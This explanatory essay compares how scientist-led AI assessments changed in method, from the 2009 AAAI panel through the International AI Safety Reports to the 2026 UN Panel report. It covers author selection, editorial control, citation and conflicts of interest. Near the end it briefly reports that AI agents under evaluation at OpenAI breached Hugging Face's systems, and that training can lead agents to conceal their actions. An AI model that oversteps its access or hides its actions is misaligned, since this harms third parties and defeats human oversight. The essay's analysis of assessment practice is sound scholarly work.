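# How scientist-led assessments of AI changed in method, from the 2009 AAAI panel to the 2025 International AI Safety Report

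## The assessments and what each set out to do

A scientific assessment is a document in which experts judge what is known about a question for decision-makers. Climate policy has had one since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issued its first report. Assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) began later and have taken less consistent forms. In 2009 two computer scientists published about 1,900 words on behalf of a panel of 25 invited researchers. Over the following years there was a university study meant to last a century, an open letter, a list of principles and a one-sentence warning. By the middle of 2026 governments could consult two recurring international reports: the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contribute, and the report of a 40-member United Nations panel.

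The conveners of the short and long documents wanted different things, so the short ones are not failed attempts at the long ones. The conveners chose among three forms of assessment that support different kinds of conclusion.

### Three forms of assessment

An expert panel is a small group of invited specialists who discuss a question and report their collective judgement. This is useful when no literature on the question exists yet. For example, the panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008 discussed the prospect of criminals or hostile governments building learning and reasoning into malicious software. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they knew of no such case, so a review of published cases would have found none. But a panel cannot show that its judgement is correct, or that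 other specialists share it. If the report leaves out the reasoning, a reader who doubts a finding has little except the panelists' standing by which to judge it.

A consensus statement is a short text limited to what nearly all participants or signatories will endorse. It firmly establishes only that certain people put their names to certain words, which can matter a great deal when the public believes that no serious scientist holds a view. Wording that almost everyone can accept tends to be general, and two people may sign the same sentence while disagreeing about its meaning, its urgency and what to do about it. A count of signatures also doesn't show what share of readers agreed, since nobody records who read the text and declined to sign.

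An evidence synthesis reviews published research on set questions and reports what it does and does not show. Readers can trace a claim to its source and dispute it there, which they cannot do with a panel's verdict or a list of names. Gaps in the research also count as findings. But faults in the literature carry over into the synthesis. Where studies are few or companies keep their results private, the writers can report little beyond that fact, and a lack of published evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. The writers also choose which questions to ask and which studies to trust, and a reference list alone does not explain those choices.

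### The documents in order

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, set up the 2009 AAAI panel. AAAI asked the panel to consider what successes AI might have and when, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Its members worked in three subgroups by email and telephone for several months, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. The two chairs summarised the results that August in what they called an interim report, pending a final one. AAAI's page for the panel still has only the chairs' report and a set of slides.

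Horvitz then took the idea to Stanford University. According to *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the plan was for a standing committee to recruit a new study panel every five years for a century, and Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014. It became the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Its first panel, 17 people led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). This was again an expert panel, but it footnoted its claims. The standing committee had deliberately limited the subject to the likely influence of AI on a typical North American city by 2030, which excluded military uses. The panel looked at eight areas of life, from transport to entertainment, and made three policy recommendations: build up technical expertise at all levels of government, remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security,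 privacy and social effects of AI systems, and spend more on interdisciplinary studies of those effects.

Meanwhile, a different group had focused on research rather than forecasting. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) used input from the attendees to write *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the questions they thought worth funding. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

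The short-term half of the paper covers economics (which jobs machines will take over, and in what order), law and ethics, and four problems in computer science. These are verification (proving that a system meets its formal specification), validity (making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still behave badly), security (protecting it against manipulation by outsiders), and control (enabling people to step in after it has started to run). The long-term half extends these problems to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The three authors called their work a natural continuation of the 2009 panel and similar efforts. They did not try to settle what the evidence showed about any particular danger, so the 8,000 people endorsed a direction for research rather than a finding. The authors offered examples of useful research and warned readers not to take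 the list as complete.

The same institute organised the Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar in January 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) called it a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. This time the aim was a consensus statement. According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers wanted to find out what vision, if any, the AI community shared. They collected views from earlier reports, listed the points where these overlapped, surveyed the attendees, revised the list and gave it to small groups at the conference for further work. The result was the 23 Asilomar Principles.

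In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the shortest of the documents, a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no evidence or proposals. Several hundred researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Governments became involved in November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's one-page *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) sets out the mandate for what became the International AI Safety Report. In it, the 29 countries represented and the European Union agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI" (the most advanced models of the day). The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair the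 report and offered to provide the secretariat. An Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives would advise.

The writers were to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further work, without producing new material. They were to inform policy but not make policy or regulatory recommendations. The report had to appear before the next summit.

They had about six months. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the Interim Report, came out in May 2024, in time for the summit in Seoul, and Bengio presented it as the beginning of a journey. Written by 75 contributors, it covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and describes research on it as "not yet settled science". The mandate called for a synthesis of research, but Bengio's foreword says the report analyses both scientific literature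 and expert opinion, so it combined the two from the outset.

The first full edition, the 2025 Report, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) names 96 experts and is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It adds topics missing from the Interim Report, such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also gives more prominence to gaps in the evidence.

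The 2026 Report, published on 3 February 2026 ahead of a summit in India, covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the earlier sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. One reason they gave was that a new United Nations body would take up broader concerns. They also added scenarios and forecasts, using research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

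That body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, here the UN Panel. The General Assembly established it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. The members first met in March and had a text ready about three months later, after one three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers opportunities and risks in seven domains, ranging from the economy to child safety. The UN Panel is made up of experts, but its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and its members describe their role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report's web page dates its release to 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

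### The documents side by side

| Document | Year | Convener | Authors or signatories | Length | References | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, interim report of the 2009 panel | 2009 | AAAI | 25 panel members; 2 chairs as authors | About 1,900 words | None | No; proposes research and public outreach |
| Russell and colleagues, research priorities and open letter | 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 3 authors; over 8,000 signatories of the letter | One journal article | More than 50 | No; proposes research |
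| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, first report | 2016 | Stanford University | 17 panel members | About 28,000 words | More than 130 footnotes | Yes, three general recommendations |
| Asilomar Principles | 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Conference attendees; later several thousand signatories | 23 principles | None | Principles, no specific measures |
| Statement on extinction risk | 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Several hundred first signatories | 22 words | None | Names a priority, no measures |
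| Bengio, Interim Report | 2024 | UK government, under the Bletchley mandate | 75 experts | 132 pages | 861 | No |
| Bengio, 2025 Report | 2025 | UK government, under the Bletchley mandate | 96 experts | 298 pages | 1,366 | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 Report | 2026 | UK government, under the Bletchley mandate | Over 100 experts | 220 pages | 1,451 | No |
| United Nations, preliminary report of the UN Panel | 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 panel members | 58 pages | 386 | No |

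Most of these figures come from the documents themselves. The word count for the AI100 report is from GeekWire, a technology news site.

The columns need careful reading. The 96 experts of the 2025 Report include the writing group, senior advisers who commented on drafts, and the nominees of governments and international organisations. Only a minority of them drafted text. The 40 members of the UN Panel are jointly responsible for their report, though the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point in it. Page counts are a loose guide to the length of the main text. The reference list begins on page 230 of the 2025 Report and on page 157 of the 2026 Report, so the newer edition has a considerably shorter main text but cites more. Reference counts can include duplicates. For example, the UN Panel's list gives the same OECD volume on school results three times within four entries.

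Size aside, five features of method set these documents apart.

- **Citation** is the choice of works that the writers rely on. It includes whether they accept preprints, research papers made public before or without peer review.
- **Grading** is the way writers express how strongly the evidence supports a claim. In some fields they use a scale fixed in advance, or tie words such as "likely" to defined probabilities.
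- **Catastrophic risk** is a test of any method, because nobody can observe the outcome beforehand and the experts' own expectations differ widely.
- **Disagreement** can disappear into a phrase such as "the panel felt", or it can stay visible to the reader. The Interim Report has a separate section for differing views.
- **Updating** concerns how soon new findings replace old ones. AI100 planned on five years between reports, while the 2025 and 2026 Reports appeared about twelve months apart.

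## Who is chosen to write, and who decides the wording

All five of these features depend on the authors, so we begin with how they were chosen. In 2009, the president of AAAI, a professional association, convened the panel. For the 2025 Report, a Chair commissioned by the British government picked about two thirds of the contributors, and governments and international bodies nominated the rest. The 2025 Report also had written rules for who could overrule whom.

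### The 2009 panel

Horvitz commissioned the study as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and the two wrote the report. AAAI's web page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 members, including both chairs, but does not explain how the association selected them. Horvitz and Selman describe the members as leading AI researchers, well known for their work on theory and practice.

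The panel had three subgroups. One studied the pace of AI progress and the public's fears about losing control of AI, another studied nearer-term problems such as privacy and malicious use, and the third studied ethics and law. The panel met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February. The caption to the group photograph names 19 people, so six members seem to have been absent, including Peter Stone, who later led the first AI100 panel.

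The chairs had hoped their write-up would be crisp and easy for scientists and the public to digest, like the report of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. They describe no vote, no circulation of drafts and no procedure for a member who disagreed with the summary. When they write that the panel was "overall skeptical" about something, readers are relying on the two chairs' account of what 25 people thought.

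No member of the panel represented a government. The first subgroup reviewed the predictions of futurists, but Ray Kurzweil, whom the chairs name as a leading example, was not on the panel. The third subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, whether machines should advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and what happens when machines imitate feelings they do not have. Its members recognized a gap in the panel's expertise and saw value in engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

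This was a reasonable way for AAAI to find out what some of its most respected members thought. It was weaker evidence for outsiders, because the panelists were judging the dangers of a field on which their careers depended. The first subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The scientists may have had good grounds for their comfort, but the panel had no disinterested member whose agreement could reassure a sceptical reader.

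### How the International AI Safety Report divides the work

The International AI Safety Report had a set of written rules within three months of the Bletchley summit. They appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) and applied to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report.

Under these rules, the Chair makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice per report to give feedback on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to get its members to agree. If they fail, the Chair decides, and a member who still disagrees may have the disagreement noted in the report.

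The 96 experts whom Bengio lists as contributors to the 2025 Report divide as follows.

| Role | People | Who chose them | Say over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | UK government | Final decision |
| Scientific lead, lead writer and writing group | 30 | Chair | Draft it |
| Senior advisers | 32 | Chair | Advise the writers |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Comment on drafts |

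Of the 96, 65 were advisers. One of them, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, is the only person who was also on the 2009 panel, and he advised on the 2026 edition as well. He was one of the 25 computer scientists whose discussion the chairs summarised in 2009. For the 2025 report he was one of 32 senior advisers, whose comments the writers could accept or reject. The other senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

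The rules also call for experts with a wide range of views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The 2009 panel did not include both a prominent expert alarmed about AI and a prominent sceptic.

The secretariat influences both the choice of writers and the wording. It handles recruiting, advises the Chair on whom to appoint, convenes the government nominees, collates their comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises on how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. For the 2025 Report, eight of its ten named staff worked at the AI Safety Institute, a British government body, and the other two at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The mix was similar in 2026, after the government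 had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

Organisations outside the 96 also commented on the 2025 Report. They were 19 civil society groups, broadly defined, and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which all build the kind of system under review. OpenAI joined the reviewers for the 2026 edition. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute each reviewed the 2025 Report and supplied a member of its writing group.

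Bengio and colleagues report that specialists outside the writing team read early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups, and the writing team took up their comments "where appropriate". The edition lists the reviewers but not their requests, so a reader cannot tell whether a company asked for a change to a passage about its own products, or whether the writers agreed to it.

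### Backed by governments, written by scientists

The designers of this process wanted governments to pay attention to the report without editing it. Governments agreed to support the work before it was written and could nominate advisers, but the text did not need their approval. Bengio wrote in his foreword to the 2025 Report that the UK government's agreement to the writers' complete independence had been important to him.

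By contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Governments that have argued over the wording are more likely to accept and use the findings. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. The six months available for the Interim Report were too short for a similar approval process.

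Giving the Chair full editorial control made that speed possible, but Pouget and colleagues count it among the limitations of the process. They also list the UK's unilateral setting of the procedures and the participation of only a few dozen countries, mostly rich ones. Their view is partly an inside one, since the paper's many authors include Kwan Yee Ng, who was in the writing group of the 2025 Report, and Claire Dennis, who is listed in its secretariat.

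The rules protected the writers from instructions by the nominating governments, but the writers depended more on the British government, which chose the Chair, wrote the rules, supplied most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Many of the nominees on the advisory panel were officials. The United Arab Emirates sent someone from its Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and the UK sent the chief scientific adviser of the department responsible for the report. Others were academics, and Japan nominated an executive at Sony. According to the panel's published terms, members also promote the findings in their own countries, so the same official may comment on a draft and later present the result at home.

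It is somewhat unclear which of the scientists had the last word. The rules give it to Bengio, as Chair, but the 2025 Report says its writers collectively had "full discretion" under his leadership. These statements can both be true if Bengio seldom overruled his colleagues, but no published record shows how often he did. The Chair also has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, yet its disclaimer says it does not represent his views. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent", which is more plausible because he could decide the report's scope and wording.

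None of these documents describes a government forcing a change to the text. This is weak evidence of independence, because comments on drafts are private and a forced change would leave no public trace.

### Why there are no policy recommendations

The UK government's Bletchley mandate banned policy recommendations. The February 2024 rules repeat that ban and also require neutrality on policy issues.

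Earlier groups had given advice more freely. The 2009 panel called for public outreach and for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, protecting privacy and defending against malicious uses of AI. Its recommendations were meant more for scientists and their funders than for legislators. The Asilomar Principles went further into politics, for example by opposing an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. No government was answerable for either text, because AAAI could advise its own community without government approval and people who signed the Principles spoke for themselves.

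Neither British document explains the ban. Pouget and colleagues' explanation is that an assessment that prescribes solutions can lose its scientific credibility and become entangled in global politics. This is persuasive because the 2025 advisory panel had nominees from the United States, China and the European Union, which take very different approaches to regulating AI. If the writers had recommended a licence for every frontier model, for example, each nominee would have had to defend the idea at home or disown the report. The ban also made it easier for Bengio to serve as Chair. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but governments that disagreed with him could still support a report in which he could not recommend policies.

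Even without recommendations, a report's choice of subject reflects a judgement about what deserves attention. Concentrating on the risks of the most advanced systems favours some governments' concerns over others', and Pouget and colleagues point out that many countries care at least as much about the benefits. A country worried mainly about being left behind by AI would have commissioned a report with a different focus.

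The organisers defined the limits of the advisory panel's role more explicitly in 2026. Bengio and colleagues state at the head of the panel's entry that its members "provided technical feedback only", and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The 2025 contributor list has no such notice.

### The American withdrawal

The 2025 Report came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The American on the advisory panel was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, who had joined under the previous administration. In July 2025, under the new administration, the membership list for Bengio's panel still included an American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department.

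By February 2026 there was no American nominee, and Bengio and colleagues counted 29 nominating nations, down from 30. Bengio confirmed that month that the United States had declined to back the report. It had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, so the reason remains unclear. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

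It is also unclear exactly what the United States refused. Under the February 2024 rules, nominees comment on drafts and may have a differing view noted, but governments do not sign at any stage. Those rules covered only the first two publications, and the UK had planned to review them before any further report.

The loss of American backing probably had little effect on the writing. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon were on the 2026 writing team, and the largest American AI companies reviewed the draft. The writers published even though the country with most of the leading AI developers had withdrawn its backing, which is good evidence for one part of the independence claim. Under line-by-line approval, one determined government can hold up a summary for days or force a weaker sentence into it. But nobody outside the process knows whether the writers softened anything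 while American officials were still commenting. The loss of backing matters more for the report's use, because the American government has the most direct authority over the companies concerned.

### Appointing the UN Panel

On 12 February, nine days after the 2026 Report appeared, the United States opposed the other international assessment as well. Its representative at the General Assembly called for a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members of the UN Panel, described the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and complained that the selection had not been transparent. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the list passed by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. The members serve for three years.

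The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes an open call in autumn 2025 that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, taking into account expertise, discipline, region, gender and nominations from member states. No country may have more than two nationals on the panel. The search was much wider than AAAI's in 2009 or Bengio's for his writing group, but the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole and could not easily reject an individual candidate.

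Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of the experts, a Russian nominee who, its representative said, had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. The British representative asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how countries disagreed over government influence when they negotiated the panel's creation. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding its administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the countries passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leadership to work out the rules. At the climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of member states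 sets the procedures, including those on conflicts of interest.

Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN involve governments deeply in its report and leave independent science to a separate body. Governments did nearly the opposite, creating a second scientist-led assessment with Bengio as co-chair. His research interests therefore influence both of the main international reports, so agreement between them is not fully independent confirmation.

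The United States still took some part in the UN process. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a White House adviser spoke at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, where the panel presented its first report.

### The dispute over members' interests

Rich and poor countries agreed that the UN Panel should be independent of the technology industry. Oweke doubts this is achievable, given that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any potential financial, professional or personal conflict of interest.

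A week after the first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that these safeguards were too weak. The panel had named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from technology wealth. But it gave no amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations by individual members. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders could not check. They also observed that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some prominent members, and that the panel had not published how it ranked its topics. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to stem from hostility to the project.

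Other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. For the UN Panel, Tucker and colleagues preferred the European Medicines Agency's approach, along with a conflicts committee and rules for when a member must step aside.

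The issue returned in September 2026. On 21 September, the panel released a brief on an incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. According to Ahmed, the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in its reply.

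Such an acknowledgement does not establish that any finding was wrong. A shared donor is a weaker tie than a salary, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. In the panel's press release, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members fault basic security practices and warn that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. This suggests that the panel was not shielding the company, although someone who had funded a competitor might welcome harsh findings about OpenAI. Readers would need to know which members had which ties, how much money was involved and whether those members worked on the brief to judge the matter. Public declarations would have supplied much of this information before the dispute began.

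In 2009 AAAI asked for less disclosure of interests than the International AI Safety Report later did. Its list of panel members omits their employers, and the chairs' report shows Horvitz's job at Microsoft only through his email address. The main conflict of interest was still easy to see, because all the members worked in the field they were judging. Wider recruitment has diluted that shared interest, but it has also brought in more employers, donors and governments, whose influence is harder to trace. The rules for the International AI Safety Report call for openness about contributors' interests. The 2025 contributor list gives affiliations and notes that two senior advisers, Pascale Fung and Olubayo Adekanmbi, served before moving to Meta and EqualyzAI respectively, but it does not cover grants or shareholdings.

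## What is cited and how sources are chosen

Horvitz and Selman's 2009 report has no reference list and names almost none of its sources, which leaves readers little to check. Horvitz and Selman mention that panelists reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, but don't list what the panelists read. The only works about AI that a reader could look up from the text are Isaac Asimov's robot stories and a book and film called *The Singularity Is Near*.

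The lack of a reading list matters most for the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, because readers can't tell whether the panelists had considered the strongest arguments for these possibilities or only the popular ones. The panelists had done the reading and could have listed it in half a page. The chairs also praise existing research on privacy without naming any of it.

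Six years later, Russell and colleagues cited literature for nearly every topic they proposed. Their short passage on autonomous weapons, for example, has separate references for humanitarian law, calls for a ban, the meaning of human control and the danger of accidental wars. An item on machine ethics is one of the few without a citation. The first entry in their reference list is the 2009 panel.

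These citations mostly show where a discussion is going on, which is enough for a research agenda, but they do less to support factual claims. The three authors write that researchers differ widely on the chance of building AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, but they cite no survey. They do cite Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. These famous mistakes show that eminent scientists can be wrong about the future, but not what AI researchers believed in 2015.

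Progress after that was uneven. The first AI100 report footnoted its claims in 2016, but the Asilomar Principles cited nothing in 2017.

### Six indicators of quality

The UK government's rules of February 2024 for the International AI Safety Report allow some sources that are not peer-reviewed, because the field moves so fast. But writers must be rigorous in citing "only high-quality sources" and must acknowledge the limitations of the evidence where relevant. The rules do not define high quality, so Bengio gave six indicators of it in the 2025 Report. These are paraphrased here, with an assessment of how far two careful readers would agree when applying each one.

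| A high-quality source... | Would two readers agree? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| makes an original contribution that advances the field | Often not | Specialists can check originality, but it may take years to see whether a paper advanced anything |
| engages fully and accurately with earlier research | Partly | Readers can compare a summary with the original, but "comprehensively" has no fixed meaning |
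| discusses possible objections in good faith | Partly | Objections are either there or not; good faith is a judgement about motive |
| describes its methods and examines the choice of them | Mostly | The description is on the page, though readers may differ on how critical the discussion is |
| states its methodological limitations clearly | Mostly | The statement is on the page, though a paper can admit small faults and omit a large one |
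| has influenced the scientific community | No, as worded | The indicator has no measure, threshold or date |

Influence is the weakest of the six indicators. It is vague, and it excludes very recent papers, which a report on a fast-moving field most needs. A paper published a month before the report was finished has had no time to influence anyone. Influence can also come from the importance of a product, since researchers everywhere read the technical report on a leading model, however little it discloses. Bengio could have made this indicator repeatable by naming a citation database and a minimum count, but it would still measure how well known a paper is rather than its quality.

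The writers also had to judge their own work. The Chair, a senior adviser or a member of the writing group wrote or co-wrote at least seven of the first 50 references. This is unsurprising because the organisers recruit leading researchers, and leaving such work out would have made the report worse. But researchers are poorly placed to decide whether their own papers advanced the field, and the February 2024 rules do not mention this kind of interest.

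More importantly, Bengio does not say how many of the indicators a source must meet. He introduces them with the word "include", so the list is also incomplete. Some of the report's sources would meet almost none of them. For example, the report cites OpenAI's price list for ChatGPT, which describes no methods and answers no objections but is still the right source for what ChatGPT costs. It also cites a newspaper article about a chip shortage.

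A source's quality therefore depends on the claim it has to support, and the indicators fit only research papers. The indicators are useful advice for writers, but no outsider could use them to show that a given source should have been left out.

### What the asterisk marks

In the 2025 Report's reference list, an asterisk marks sources with ties to the AI industry. A source gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it as a report, or if it is a preprint and at least 50 per cent of its authors list affiliations with such companies. According to a note, the classification is for information only and "should not be considered exhaustive".

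Bengio cites two studies of productivity gains from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. One found gains of 8–22 per cent, and the other, a preprint, found 56 per cent. Only the preprint has an asterisk. A reader who notices the asterisk may reasonably put more weight on the lower range.

The first 50 of the 1,366 references show how the convention works in practice.

| Type of source, as listed | Entries | With an asterisk |
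|---|---|---|
| Journal articles and conference papers | 13 | 0 |
| Preprints | 19 | 14 |
| Reports and model documentation from AI companies | 15 | 15 |
| Web publications of other organisations | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 30 |

Of the first 50 entries, 60 per cent have an asterisk, and only about a quarter appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings. These entries are not typical, because sources are numbered in order of first citation and the report opens with a catalogue of AI products, for which the makers' own documents are the obvious references. Among the last 91 entries, many of which concern privacy and media literacy, only about 12 have an asterisk. The report depends most on companies where it describes what the leading models are and what they can do.

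Some of the labels are wrong or hard to explain. The one asterisk among the three web publications is on a publication by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a definition of open-source software. Two papers on the weaknesses of language models have the same five authors, but only the earlier one has an asterisk. Both labels can be right only if some of the five changed affiliation between the papers.

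The rule itself causes a bigger distortion. Since the authorship test applies only to preprints, a paper loses its asterisk once a journal or conference accepts it, even if company employees wrote all of it. At least four such papers among the first 50 have no asterisk. They include a paper by OpenAI researchers on training language models with human feedback and the *Nature* article on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Further down the list, a paper on giving language models chemistry tools appears twice in a row, first as a workshop paper with no asterisk and then as a preprint, by the same six authors, with one.

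Peer review gives some protection against authors who favour their employer's product, which is an argument for the exemption. But reviewers rarely have access to a company's models or data, and they see only the experiments the company chose to submit. Because of the exemption, counting asterisks underestimates how much of the evidence comes from the industry. The asterisk also reflects employment rather than funding, so a university study paid for by an AI company would not get one.

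Besides the chemistry paper, the list duplicates a preprint on the performance of Nvidia chips, which appears under two reference numbers with identical details. These errors are minor for a list of this length.

### Depending on what companies publish

The asterisk shows which claims rest on company evidence, but it cannot make up for evidence that companies withhold. The 2025 Report states that OpenAI's o1 model performs at the 89th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The source is OpenAI's own description of the model, and only the asterisk indicates this. For another result, that leading models completed nearly 40 per cent of a set of 77 tasks, the Report was also able to cite METR, an independent organisation that ran the tests. This is considerably better evidence, because METR does not sell the models.

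Bengio had even less evidence to draw on when OpenAI announced its o3 model after the writers had finished the report. In a note at the front, he described the early test results OpenAI had shared and treated them as a sign that progress might be speeding up. He also warned that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside such tests.

Companies' tests for dangerous capabilities are harder still to assess. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders can see that decision, but the details of the tests are often confidential. A company's admission of a hazard is more believable than a denial because it may invite regulation, though it may also serve the company's interests by advertising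 how powerful the product is.

A large part of the evidence seems to be unavailable to outsiders. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how developers of AI safety benchmarks understand their own work, found that participants from industry relied heavily on internal evaluations, which companies rarely share or open to outside scrutiny. These evaluations often draw on records of how people use a product and on staff attempts to make it misbehave. Academics seldom have any such usage records. The study relies on participants' own accounts, but the 2025 Report describes the same gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows.

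In medicine, similarly, a review of published drug trials is too favourable if manufacturers withhold trials that failed. Citing every company document would not solve this problem for AI, because the companies decide which documents exist.

### Comparison with a systematic review

A systematic review is the strictest form of evidence synthesis. The reviewers set a question and write down which kinds of study they will include. They search named databases with published search terms, then record how many studies they found, how many they rejected and why. Another team can repeat the search and check whether it finds the same studies. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on using generative AI in such reviews, recommends two established reporting standards, PRISMA and ROSES.

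The 2025 Report has no published search strategy, no inclusion criteria beyond the six indicators and no record of exclusions. The February 2024 rules require openness about the sources *used*, and a reference list provides that. But the list doesn't show which studies the writers read and rejected, or which they never found.

The range given for GitHub Copilot, 8 to 56 per cent, shows why this matters. A systematic reviewer would have searched for every study, up to a stated date, that compared programmers with and without an AI assistant, and listed those that failed the entry requirements. Readers would then know whether the range covered all published results. Without such a search, it may cover only the studies the writers happened to know.

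The UK government never asked for a systematic review, and one would have been a poor fit, most obviously because strict entry requirements could have excluded much of the best evidence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed research on AI safety and accepted only peer-reviewed work. It acknowledges that this left out a significant part of the field, since researchers often release safety work first as preprints and some of the discussion takes place on online forums. The search dates from 1 November 2023, more than a year before the review came out.

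Preprints are also commonly cited in debates about AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on AI regulation and found that preprints made up 41.9 per cent of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). The proportion did not differ detectably between comments from businesses and those from other kinds of organisation. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, so a writer who waited for peer review could not have cited them at the time. Some of the other 520 were probably too recent to have been through peer review, and some may never pass it.

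The 2025 Report's breadth also makes a systematic review difficult. Such a review normally answers one narrow question, but the Report covers subjects from cyberattacks to copyright, each of which would need several reviews. The sources are too varied to judge with one checklist, because a controlled experiment, a theoretical argument and a company's account of its own model can be wrong in different ways. Rating the strength of a finding drawn from all three is a separate problem.

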